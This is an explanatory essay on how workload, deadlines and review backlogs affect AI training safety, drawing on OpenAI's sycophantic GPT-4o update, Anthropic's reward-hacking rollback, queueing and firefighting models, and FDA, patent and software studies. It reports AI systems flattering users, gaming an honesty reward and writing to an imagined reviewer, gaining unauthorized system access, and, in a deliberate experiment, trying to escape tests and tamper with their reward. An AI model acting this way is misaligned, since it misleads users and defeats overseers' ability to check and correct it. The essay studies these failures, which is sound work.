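OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check. The new model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

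Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said that it felt slightly off. Several were worried about its tone and style, but none of the testing explicitly identified sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems, but the launch process had no test for it.

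OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers, and it chose the numbers. It has since called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor way to detect flattery. OpenAI says that such tests look at measures including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had just trained the model to earn good ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would score well on them, and so would one that had improved, so the good result did little to show which had happened. Only the testers were reported to have noticed any sign of a problem.

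After the launch, OpenAI read the warning signs much faster. Staff watched early use for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night, they tried to limit the harm by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They began the full rollback on Monday.

OpenAI does not name time pressure as a cause in its account. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback", but this refers to users' immediate reactions, not to a deadline. There is some evidence of a fast tempo, since OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks. It also expected this update to be fairly subtle, and people probably check a routine, subtle update less suspiciously than a new model. But a team with plenty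 of time could have made the same mistake if it trusted metrics over testers' impressions. Another week of the same tests would probably have produced the same good results, so extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to find out what the testers meant.

### Anthropic discards three days of training

In February 2026, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model began to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. It had apparently learned that this was worthwhile from tasks that mentioned a reviewer, and then did it on tasks that didn't. It was also adding large numbers of disclaimers and caveats, which earned it a reward meant to encourage honesty.

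Anthropic treated both habits as signs of reward hacking, although both have innocent explanations. A note in a code comment can be good practice, and a model that adds more caveats could be getting more honest. A team in a hurry might have been pleased with the rising honesty score. Anthropic discarded three days of training by returning to a checkpoint from before the model had learned the habits, and changed the RL environments so that the model would not learn them again.

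Anthropic dealt with the cause of the habits by changing the environments, whereas OpenAI's instruction to GPT-5.5 about goblins did not address the cause. Anthropic also acted during the run. If it had waited, the model might have kept learning to write for an imagined judge, which could have made its later behavior harder to interpret.

### Why one company stopped and the other didn't

The most useful difference was probably how specific the signs were. Someone who suspects that a model is writing to imaginary reviewers can search thousands of transcripts for "reviewer" and check whether each task mentioned one. The search might take an hour and could show that the suspicion is wrong. The testers' description, "slightly off", couldn't be searched for, but OpenAI could have asked them which answers bothered them, then given the old and new models the same questions. A few questions from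 users with obviously bad plans might have exposed the flattery. In the diagnosis model's terms, the testers had raised an alternative explanation, but nobody ran the tests that could have supported it.

The computing cost of going back seems a weaker explanation, because by that measure OpenAI had the easier choice. Holding the GPT-4o update would have required no retraining, since the previous version still worked, though OpenAI would have lost some time and delayed the update's other improvements. Anthropic had to throw away three days of computing on a very large model, a larger loss but one that was easy to calculate. OpenAI would have had to hold back something users appeared to like because of a vague feeling, and the person who argued for that might have found it hard to justify afterwards.

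Catching a problem also depends on who is looking and what they are looking for. Anthropic did not detect reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 until late in training, and it had been building tools since then to monitor what its models learn in reinforcement learning. By the time it trained Mythos Preview, it had these tools and caught the problem early enough to lose only three days. This comparison is in some ways more informative than the one between Anthropic and OpenAI because it involves a single company, but many other things had changed between the two models, so the tools may not explain all of the improvement. OpenAI's testers were experienced too, but they were judging the model's general feel and were not checking for sycophancy.

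Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, and the companies chose what to disclose. OpenAI was explaining a failure that its users had already seen. Anthropic described its rollback six months later, in a post about its safety work after its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic does not say who first noticed the notes, whether anyone argued against going back, or whether a release date was at stake.

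The same post also reports that human reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the company's automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Each warning was about a specific environment and came from a tool built to find this kind of fault, but the reviewers still chose the more comfortable explanation. By April, the company had frozen all changes to its production RL environments.

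## What happens when work arrives faster than it can be checked

Before Anthropic froze its RL environments in April 2026, it had been making them faster than it could check them. Unchecked work piles up whenever more arrives each week than gets checked, even without a deadline.

### A queue with one checker

The simplest model of this is a queue with one checker. Environments arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a week, and the checker can get through an average of μ a week. If λ is less than μ, the average time from an environment's arrival to the end of its check is:

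average time = 1 / (μ − λ)

The formula assumes that arrivals are independent and that some checks take much longer than others (strictly, that the gaps between arrivals and the lengths of checks are both exponentially distributed). The figures in the table are illustrative and assume a checker who can do 50 checks in a 40-hour week.

| Arrivals a week (λ) | Time the checker is busy | Average time to a finished check | Average number of unfinished checks |
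|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 0.1 week (4 hours) | 4 |
| 45 | 90% | 0.2 week (8 hours) | 9 |
| 48 | 96% | 0.5 week (20 hours) | 24 |
| 49 | 98% | 1 week (40 hours) | 49 |
| 55 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows by 5 a week |

If a checker can handle 50 environments a week, going from 40 arrivals a week to 48 adds only 20% to the work but makes each check take five times as long to come back. Random arrivals come in bunches, and the checker can't spend a quiet Monday on environments that won't arrive until Thursday. At 40 arrivals, the checker has a fifth of the week free and soon clears a bunch, but at 48 only 4% is free, and the next bunch often arrives before the last one is cleared. At 55 arrivals the checker never catches up, and after six months about 130 environments are waiting.

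A manager who sees the checker idle for one day a week may well send more work. Going from 40 arrivals to 45 adds only four hours to the average time, but going from 45 to 49 adds another 32.

In this model, a temporary surge does no lasting harm. If 50 extra environments arrive at once on top of the usual 40 a week, the checker clears the extra in about five weeks. But the model assumes that the checker works the same way however long the queue gets, which isn't true of real people.

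### Cutting corners

Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, list the ways people respond to too much work: ignoring some items, getting some wrong, putting some off, starting with the important ones, skimming the details, handling similar items together or reducing the amount of work that comes in. Skimming is riskier than some of the other responses, which can be sensible. For example, if fifty environments come from one template, checking the template carefully may be better than checking all fifty badly.

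Suppose 55 environments arrive each week, and the checker shortens every check by a sixth, which raises capacity from 50 checks a week to 60. If no environments come back, the average time from arrival to the end of checking falls to 0.2 week. If 5% come back because the checker missed something, the average is half a week. If 10% come back, 60 checks finish only 54 environments, so the backlog still grows.

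In training, a flawed environment may never come back to the person who checked it. It goes into the training mix, the model learns from it, and the fault appears weeks later in the model's behavior, where it may go unnoticed. The checker's queue therefore doesn't reveal the problem, and it may even be shorter than a more careful colleague's.

Shortcuts are common in other industries for a similar reason. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies, from semiconductors to oil. In its account, output depends on how long people work and how much each hour of work produces (the capability of the process). Supervisors who skip maintenance gain production time immediately, while the machines take a while to get worse. An engineer who skips the documentation finishes sooner but has a harder time fixing bugs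 weeks or months later.

The delay makes it hard to learn that the shortcut was a mistake. It also makes the alternative, improving the process, unattractive, because the benefits take a few months to appear for something simple, such as the output of machines in a workshop, and up to several years for product development. Repenning and Sterman add that improvements stop helping sooner where products and people change quickly. AI companies are probably an extreme case, because a monitor that detects one model's tricks may miss those of the next model two months later.

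### Firefighting

A team that falls behind usually starts by working longer hours. When it can't add more hours, it spends less time on improvement, which lowers its capability and puts it further behind. A manager at an electronics plant described this to Repenning and Sterman as "a kind of snowball effect". Supervisors there were so busy keeping the line running that they never found out why it kept stopping.

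Repenning (2001), in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*, turned this into a mathematical model. A company launches one product a year, and each product takes two years. The first year is for preventive work, such as finding out what customers want, and the second is for design and testing. Two products are always under way, and engineers give priority to the one nearer its launch. As one project manager put it, "the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch". Preventive work gets whatever time is left:

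error rate = a + b × (1 − share of preventive work done last year)

share done this year = (capacity − D / (1 − error rate)) / C

D is the number of design tasks and C is the number of preventive tasks. The errors that happen whatever the company does are a, and those that prevention can avoid are b. Dividing D by (1 − error rate) accounts for repeating each faulty task until it is right. The share must be between 0 and 1.

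Suppose two teams can each do 80 tasks a year, and each has 45 design tasks and 20 preventive ones. The error rate is 10% with full prevention and 60% with none. The teams differ only in how much preventive work they did last year.

| Preventive work done | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 60% | 40% |
| This year | 79% | 25% |
| Next year | 100% | 0% |

Team B's error rate this year is 40%, so the design work takes 75 tasks and leaves time for only five preventive ones. That raises next year's error rate to 47.5%, and the design work then exceeds the team's capacity. The dividing line between recovery and decline is about 48%. If both teams could do only 75 tasks a year, the dividing line would rise to about 65%, and Team A would decline too.

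A single year of extra work can do a company lasting damage. In one of Repenning's simulations, a company recovered from a one-year, 20% increase in work but never recovered from a 25% increase, even though the workload went straight back to normal. A company can rule this out by having enough people to do all the work without any prevention. In the example, that means capacity for 112.5 tasks a year, when a well-run team needs only 70. Repenning points out that this extra capacity cancels the savings that prevention was meant to bring.

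The model has fixed launch dates, so it combines time pressure with tempo. The same thing could happen without launch dates in a team that supplies environments to a training run, because the next batch will nearly always seem more urgent than rebuilding the tools that check it. The model also assumes that prevention works. If rebuilding the tools takes more time than it saves, neglecting that work does no harm.

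Companies may also create some of the hurry themselves. For *The speed trap*, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) spent 19 months observing an Internet start-up. They found that the need for speed can also come from a company's own past emphasis on speed, although managers usually attribute it to the market. An AI company could fall into this trap if quick releases led its customers and staff to expect that pace to continue. The study covered only one start-up, so it can't show how common such traps are.

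### When the backlog slows the checker

In the simple queue, a temporary surge always clears eventually. Rudolph and Repenning show how it could fail to clear if the backlog itself makes people work worse. Their model deals with large numbers of ordinary problems that people know how to solve. Jenny Rudolph later helped model the anesthesia residents, who had to explain a single puzzling problem.

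It grew out of studies of disasters such as the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people. The crew of one plane had to deal with a diversion, a limit on their working hours, a narrow runway, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages, none of which was very unusual.

In the model, problems that nobody has solved stay in a backlog and cause stress:

stress = (backlog / time allowed to clear it) / normal working rate

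A little stress makes people work faster and shrinks the backlog, but too much makes them slower and less accurate, so the backlog grows and causes more stress. When Rudolph and Repenning doubled the number of problems arriving for one minute, their simulated crew recovered. When they raised it by 120% instead, the crew did not recover. By about the seventh minute, it was solving problems more slowly than they arrived, even though the arrival rate had long since returned to normal.

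Uneven arrivals are dangerous for the same reason. With an average of ten problems a minute, the crew coped when the standard deviation was one, but when it was two, the crew lasted about an hour and then collapsed within minutes. Even with the steadiest arrivals the researchers tested, crews lasted from 78 to 15,000 minutes, so a long record of coping is weak evidence that a team has spare capacity.

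The research on momentum supports stopping to reconsider, but the model implies that the time this takes could be enough to cause the collapse when a team is near the tipping point. Rudolph and Repenning instead recommend setting rules in advance, such as the fixed time at which Everest climbers must turn back, or reducing the number of arrivals. One night, an aircraft carrier had five planes waiting to land, three of them with mechanical trouble. The ship eventually sent the worst one to an airfield on land. That plane ran out of fuel on the way and its crew ejected safely, but the others landed without incident. Rudolph and Repenning think that giving up a $38 million plane may have prevented something worse.

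This model is a weaker guide to training than the firefighting model. The link between stress and performance was first found in experiments that gave electric shocks to mice, and critics doubt that it applies as widely as people claim. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for emergencies that last minutes or hours, but acknowledge that it often does not appear in studies of stress over weeks or months. Environment reviewers work over weeks and can rest overnight.

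A long backlog might slow reviewers down for more ordinary reasons, such as having to answer messages from everyone who is waiting. Rudolph and Repenning suggest watching for a backlog that keeps growing while the rate of finished work first rises and then falls. Teams could easily track this pattern for training environments, though nobody seems to have tested whether it works as a warning.

### Anthropic's environments in spring 2026

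Anthropic's account of its backlog closely matches the simple queue. The company had expanded its monitoring from a handful of classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) to an automated review of every environment before and during training, but a person still had to judge each flag. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than ever, and faster than its systems could vet them. Reward hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than staff could filter them out or fix them.

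The number of environments that human reviewers must check is the number produced multiplied by the share that the monitor flags. Suppose a company makes 400 environments a week, the monitor flags 10% of them, and reviewers can judge 50 flags a week. The 40 flags cause little delay. If production rises to 550 environments a week, 55 flags arrive each week and the backlog keeps growing. The same thing happens if production stays at 400 and a better monitor flags 14%. A company that improves its detection without adding reviewers can therefore fall further behind on reviews.

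The account also fits the idea that capability erodes gradually. While tracing how some runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought, Anthropic found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. In early April, its security team similarly judged that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defenses. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers from new products to security, reliability and privacy work to catch up on prevention.

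But Anthropic does not explain why the code got messy. Staff may have put off tidying it because new environments seemed more urgent, which would fit the firefighting model. Code also gets messy in teams that aren't overloaded, particularly when many people add to it. The reviewers who wrongly dismissed flags may have been cutting corners or using poor criteria.

The tipping-point model cannot be tested here without weekly counts of new environments, flags and decisions, which would show whether the reviewers slowed down as the backlog grew. Anthropic has not published these counts. It also does not explain why it was making so many environments, so it is unclear whether it was in a speed trap or responding to competitors.

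The accidental training on the chain of thought may have another explanation. The post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was directly responsible for all of them. If so, a shared standard or one person in charge would have helped more than extra reviewers. Both explanations could be true, since a fast-growing company is likely to have too few reviewers and unclear responsibilities.

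Anthropic has some evidence of the harm unchecked environments can do. It deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked simulated company systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training misbehaved less, and so did several of the company's public models. The experiment shows the danger of a large concentration of flawed environments, but most environments in an ordinary training run are sound. Letting through one flawed environment in ten, or one in a hundred, could do much less harm.

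### How AI-written code changes the load

AI increases the arrival rate, λ, because people can produce more work for others to check. In software, this work usually arrives as pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before merging them into the main code. The research group Epoch AI analyzed merged pull requests in the public code of OpenAI's Codex and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of the days when a person contributed, their changes would have taken more than 24 hours of unaided work. The times are estimates, but a reviewer could easily receive more code from one colleague in a day than anyone used to write in several.

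Anthropic's engineers report a similar change. In a company survey in late 2025, 132 of them estimated that AI made them 50% more productive, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. They also reported more pull requests per engineer per day. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but better measurements are hard to get. O'Reilly adds that the AI evaluator METR has almost given up on controlled comparisons because the developers who like AI most will no longer work without it.

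Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites March 2026 results from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As teams went from low to high use of AI, developers merged considerably more pull requests, the median review took 441.5% longer, and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%.

If the measured review time includes waiting, a nearly full queue could produce much of the increase, so each review may not take more than five times the effort. In the first example, 20% more work made checks take five times as long. But waiting alone would not explain the extra incidents. Reviewers may have been skimming, the AI-written code may have been worse, or the teams that adopted AI fastest may have been changing in other ways too. Faros AI also has a commercial interest in the subject.

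Some companies set targets that add to the load. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that committed in mid-2025 to doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A target like this rewards engineers for writing more code, which raises the arrival rate λ. Because a change counts only once it is merged, the target also gives reviewers a reason to approve quickly, which raises the review rate μ, possibly by making the checks worse.

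Less is known about AI-run experiments. If an agent starts twenty training experiments overnight, someone has twenty sets of results to check in the morning and must explain any odd ones. Code is in some ways easier to review because a reviewer can run tests on it, whereas explaining a strange training result may require more experiments. The work of judging results could therefore grow faster than the work of reviewing code, but this is a guess.

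AI can raise μ too. Anthropic now has automated review of changes to its infrastructure code before they merge, and a company could let an AI reviewer approve simple changes by itself. How much this helps depends on how long the remaining changes take to check. Suppose AI tools raise a team's output from 40 changes a week to 60, and its one human reviewer can check 50. If an AI reviewer approves 36 of them, the human has 24 left, which would take about half the week if they were average changes. But the AI will probably take the easy ones. If the other 24 take twice as long as an average change used to, the human can check only 25 a week. Changes that go to the human then take an average of a week to get through review, ten times as long as before the team started using AI.

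## What studies of deadlines and fast release cycles have measured

The models of queues and firefighting show how overload could cause errors, but not how many it causes in real organizations. Some of the best data on that comes from drug regulation, because regulators approve some drugs just before a deadline and others at quieter times, and public records later show which drugs proved dangerous.

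### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no effective time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let the agency charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews. The agency had six months to review a priority drug, one that offered a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months (later ten) to review any other. If it missed the deadline for more than one drug in ten, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars.

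Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the near-deadline drugs. Because withdrawals are rare, this means those drugs were roughly 5.5 times as likely to be withdrawn. The rarity also makes the estimate imprecise. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the data are consistent with anything from a slightly higher risk to a much higher one.

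Three FDA staff members, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple (2008), replied that the study contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the result. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, the most serious kind of warning on a drug's label, but said that the FDA had missed many too. According to the corrected figures in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs later received a black-box warning or were withdrawn, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

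Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so an argument over a few records matters a good deal. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 11% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The FDA also denied that deadlines affected its judgment. CTV News quoted the agency's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, as saying the FDA won't approve a drug if it isn't ready, and can refuse approval if there is any question about safety. But reviewers can only act on a safety question they know about, and a hurried reviewer may not have found it yet.

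In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) followed up Carpenter's earlier work with a longer run of data. They began by showing that the deadlines changed the timing of FDA decisions. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. This peak did not exist before the deadlines.

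They then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, adjusting for the disease, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high for near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high. Their standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings.

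This pattern could arise without time pressure, because reviewers may have more questions about drugs of doubtful safety and so take until the deadline to approve them. Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and got similar results. That makes this alternative explanation less likely, although they acknowledge that no study of this kind can rule out hidden differences between the drugs.

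### What reviewers may skip at the end

If rushing does make drug approvals worse, the damage may happen in the last few weeks of a review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and writes the label. The label tells doctors what dose to give and who should not take the drug, so a hastily written one can make an otherwise acceptable drug dangerous. In a 2003 government survey cited by Carpenter and colleagues, FDA staff said they had too little time for debate and rushed to finish labels at the end of reviews.

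Carpenter and colleagues looked for signs of this in the agency's records. Drugs reviewed under the deadline system were significantly less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. Among drugs with deadlines, those approved just before the deadline also seemed less likely to get a committee review, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. The team did not test whether the lack of committee review led to the later safety problems, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

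Model releases have a similar last stage. By the final week, a developer has usually settled the training data and most of the rewards, but staff may still be interpreting odd results, choosing safeguards and writing the system card. Rushing could cause mistakes in this work even if staff made all the earlier decisions carefully.

### Later studies disagree

FDA staff have since published their own, longer analysis. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, followed 219 drugs that companies submitted from November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had been withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 had received new black-box warnings. How close an approval came to the review deadline predicted neither outcome, as Mezher (2017) reports in *FDA Officials*.

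With only 11 withdrawals, the study could have missed a large effect. If 28% of its drugs were approved near a deadline, as in the corrected 2008 figures, and hurry tripled the risk, about six of the 11 withdrawals would involve near-deadline drugs, compared with three if hurry had no effect. But six or more would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so even this result would not meet the usual standard of significance. The 30 warnings are better evidence, because a tripled risk would mean about 16 involved near-deadline drugs instead of eight, a difference that would almost never occur by chance.

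Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, reached the opposite conclusion about much the same period. They followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and found 1.9 times as many safety events among drugs approved near the deadline as among the others, with an interval of 1.2 to 3.1. Unlike the FDA team, they counted safety communications and included biologics, such as antibodies. HealthDay (2017) lists their 123 events as three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications.

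The same study found less than half as many safety events among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days. Reviews are often quick because the evidence is clear, so a short review is weak evidence that the reviewers rushed. The drugs approved near the deadline may have had long reviews that ended in a rush.

Deadlines might also do harm near the due date without making the whole system less safe. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law imposed deadlines. But the law also paid for more reviewers, and the extra staff could have improved the other reviews enough to make up for some rushed ones.

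Given the later results, the true effect of the FDA's deadlines is probably much smaller than the 5.5 in the original study, and it may have varied over the years. The debate has gone on this long partly because the agency approves so few new drugs that the 337 in the 2012 analysis took 15 years to accumulate.

### The December rush

Many drug regulators seem to try to finish pending reviews by the end of the year, although nobody requires them to. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of them, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month and before local holidays, including the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and the week before Lunar New Year in Asia.

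Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs for the same diseases approved in the same years. The estimate is less certain for the United States (95% interval roughly zero to 51%) than for Europe (6% to 32%). Drugs that the FDA approved just before Thanksgiving also had more adverse effects, while drugs that European regulators approved that week did not.

December drugs might have been more dangerous to begin with, or merely more popular, so Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

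- Regulators might save difficult drugs for the end of the year. But December drugs were no more novel than others, either in their chemistry or in the part of the body's machinery they acted on, and there was no jump in how long they had been under review.
- Popular drugs produce more reports because more people take them. Allowing for the size of the US market did not remove the difference.
- Companies might time risky applications to get a lax December review. For that, they would submit standard drugs in February and priority drugs in June. US drugs due for a December decision on this schedule had no more adverse effects than others.
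- Official targets might cause the surge. But those run from the date of each application, and the FDA's budget year ends in September.

When December's share of a year's drug approvals rose by nine percentage points, each drug approved that month had about 10% more reported adverse effects in the United States, and the increase was similar in Europe. This pattern fits hasty review better than it fits most other explanations. The main gap in the data is that the decision dates for rejected drugs are unknown, so nobody can check whether regulators also rejected drugs more carelessly in December.

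It is less clear that the December rush does harm overall. Cohen and colleagues estimate that it causes 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. They multiply 77 December drugs by 1,200 adverse reports per drug, treat 20% of those reports as excess, and count the 7.6% that involve a death. Under other assumptions, the estimate is as high as 9,000. These estimates are rough because the reports record only a suspicion that a drug caused the harm.

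They also leave out everyone who benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are usually too cautious, a more relaxed review might save more people than it kills. The study has no data on the benefits, so it can't determine the overall effect on welfare. But even an overcautious regulator would have no good reason to relax only in December. Cohen and colleagues suggest a second review in January for some of the drugs approved in the rush.

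### Patent examiners with less time for every case

Patent examiners are a better comparison than drug reviewers for people who check a steady stream of training environments, because patent examiners can be short of time all year, while drug reviewers hurry before certain dates.

The US Patent and Trademark Office gives examiners less time per application as they are promoted, with the time falling by roughly half between grades GS-7 and GS-14. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, by Frakes and Wasserman, followed the same examiners through a series of these promotions. In a comment to the patent office, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) estimated that the reduction in time raised the share of applications granted by about 19 percentage points, or 27%, which implies a rise from roughly 70% to 89%. Wasserman later gave the US Senate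 a range of 13% to 29% for the increase.

Examiners with less time search less for earlier inventions and make fewer time-consuming objections. The extra patents they grant are of below-average quality. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that if every examiner had as much time as those given the most, the patent office would grant nearly 20% fewer patents.

A promoted examiner is also more experienced, and might grant more patents for that reason. But examiners grant fewer patents the longer they stay at one grade, perhaps because they get better at finding grounds for rejection, so the increase after a promotion seems to come from the cut in time rather than from experience. Some of it may also come from other changes that accompany a promotion, such as how closely a supervisor checks the work. Even so, comparing examiners with themselves removes many of the differences that complicate the drug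 studies.

Patent examiners' errors mostly favor the applicant because the law presumes that an application is valid, and an examiner who can't give a reason to reject it has to grant it. Frakes and Wasserman note that examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application. An examiner with half that time finds fewer reasons to reject, and so is more likely to grant an application that should have been rejected.

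Drug regulators have no such rule, but Cohen and colleagues think they also lean toward approval. Approvals make an agency look productive, whereas a rejection brings immediate complaints and nobody sees the harm it prevented. A missed deadline is also obvious the next day, while it may take years to discover that an approval was a mistake.

In training, the default depends on how a company sets up its reviews. If a flagged environment stays in use until a reviewer proves it faulty, hurried reviewers will let through more faulty environments. If the company removes it until a reviewer clears it, hurried reviewers will mostly err by keeping good environments out, which wastes work but is much easier to correct than letting faulty ones through.

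Giving examiners more time is expensive, as the patent law blog Written Description (2014) points out in discussing these findings, so it has to prevent enough lawsuits and uncertainty to justify the expense. In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), the law professor Mark Lemley argued that most patents never matter to anyone, so it is cheaper to look hard at the few that end up in court. That reasoning works only if someone can correct the mistakes later. A court can cancel a patent long after it was granted, but a model may already have learned from a bad environment before anyone checks the environment again.

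### Hurry in software projects

Software development is closer to model training in its tools and people, but the studies are mostly weaker. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2020), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. They also found that time pressure usually comes from underestimating the work. This makes the effect of hurrying hard to isolate in studies of real projects, because a project that turns out harder than expected will probably run late and have more bugs, even if hurrying causes none of them.

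Experiments avoid that problem, and some have found advantages to working under time pressure. In *More Testers* (2013), Mäntylä and Itkonen compared one tester who had no time limit with five who had two hours each. The five found 71% more defects in about the same total time. They would also have found many of the same defects, so someone would have to sort out the duplicates. A company with ten hours to spend on one flagged transcript might learn more from several quick independent readings than from one long one, though nobody appears to have tried this with transcripts.

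In *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time and Effort* (2009), Nan and Harter used project data from a large technology company to test their expectation that moderate pressure helps and severe pressure hurts. As budget pressure increased, projects took less time and effort up to a point, and then more. Schedule pressure did not show this pattern, and Nan and Harter suspected that the clients' involvement had cancelled any benefit. The study therefore does not support the idea that a slightly tight deadline is best, and it did not measure errors.

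In 2011, the makers of the Firefox web browser switched from releasing a major version every year or so to releasing one every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions from before and after the change. Users did not report significantly more bugs per version, and developers fixed bugs faster, but the browser crashed sooner after people started it.

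The result is mildly encouraging for fast releases, but it comes from one project, and other things about Firefox changed at the same time, including how people tested it. Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues (2015) found in *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* that Firefox's testers covered a narrower range of features and looked harder at the riskiest ones. The students with 15 seconds to choose a gamble did much the same. Narrowing attention this way works well as long as people are right about where the risk is.

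### How speed can reduce errors

Many software engineers would say that frequent releases are safer because each one is smaller. If each change has a 1% chance of breaking something, a release with 50 changes has a 39% chance of containing at least one fault, and a release with five has a 5% chance. Splitting the 50 changes into smaller releases doesn't change the expected total number of faults. But when one change breaks a release of five, engineers have only five changes to check, and undoing the release loses four good changes instead of 49.

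Frequent releases can also reduce time pressure. An engineer whose feature misses an annual release has to wait a year, and will be tempted to push it in unfinished. If releases come every six weeks, the wait is only six weeks, so each deadline can matter less, provided that people are free to wait for the next one. AI companies now release models often enough for this to help, but it helps little when a manager has promised customers a particular feature by a fixed date.

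*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) studied the top executives of eight microcomputer companies. The teams that decided quickly used more information than the slow ones and considered more alternatives, several at a time. They followed current figures closely, so they already had some of the information they needed when a decision came up, and they relied on experienced advisers. If they couldn't agree, the chief executive or the responsible manager decided. Their companies also tended to perform better.

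These executives were fast by the standards of corporate strategy, taking up to about four months to make decisions that took slow teams a year or more. Success might also have made quick decisions easier, since a company with plenty of money can more easily withstand a mistake. Even so, the study identifies a practice that a training team could copy. A team that already tracks its reward scores and reads transcripts every day can consider as much information about an anomaly as a team that starts looking after an alert, and still judge it faster.

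Deadlines can be useful because people put things off. Patent examiners, for example, often leave much of their work until just before a quota is due. *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024) describes a trade-off between quotas with deadlines, which leave room for procrastination, and rewards for steady output, which may sacrifice some of the quality that comes from letting examiners arrange their own time. Delay can also do harm in training. Each extra day OpenAI took to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update would have meant another day of bad advice to users, and an investigation with no end date may never produce a fix.

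The largest body of evidence that speed and reliability go together comes from DORA, a research program at Google that surveys software teams. In *Accelerate* (2018), which draws on this research, Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that teams that released more often also had fewer failures, and that approval by an outside board did not reduce failures. Good automated tests could explain much of the link between speed and reliability, since they catch faults and let a team release often. A team that released as often without such tests might have more failures.

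AI seems to have weakened the link between fast delivery and stable delivery. In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in a team's use of AI was associated with an estimated 1.5% drop in delivery speed and a 7.2% drop in stability. DORA suspected that AI made it easy to write bigger changes, which are riskier. By the 2025 survey, which had nearly 5,000 respondents, teams that used more AI were delivering faster, but their software was still less stable. The results suggest that these teams' checking hadn't kept up with their faster coding, but they can't show that AI caused the instability, because respondents were describing their own teams at one moment.

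### How far this applies to model training

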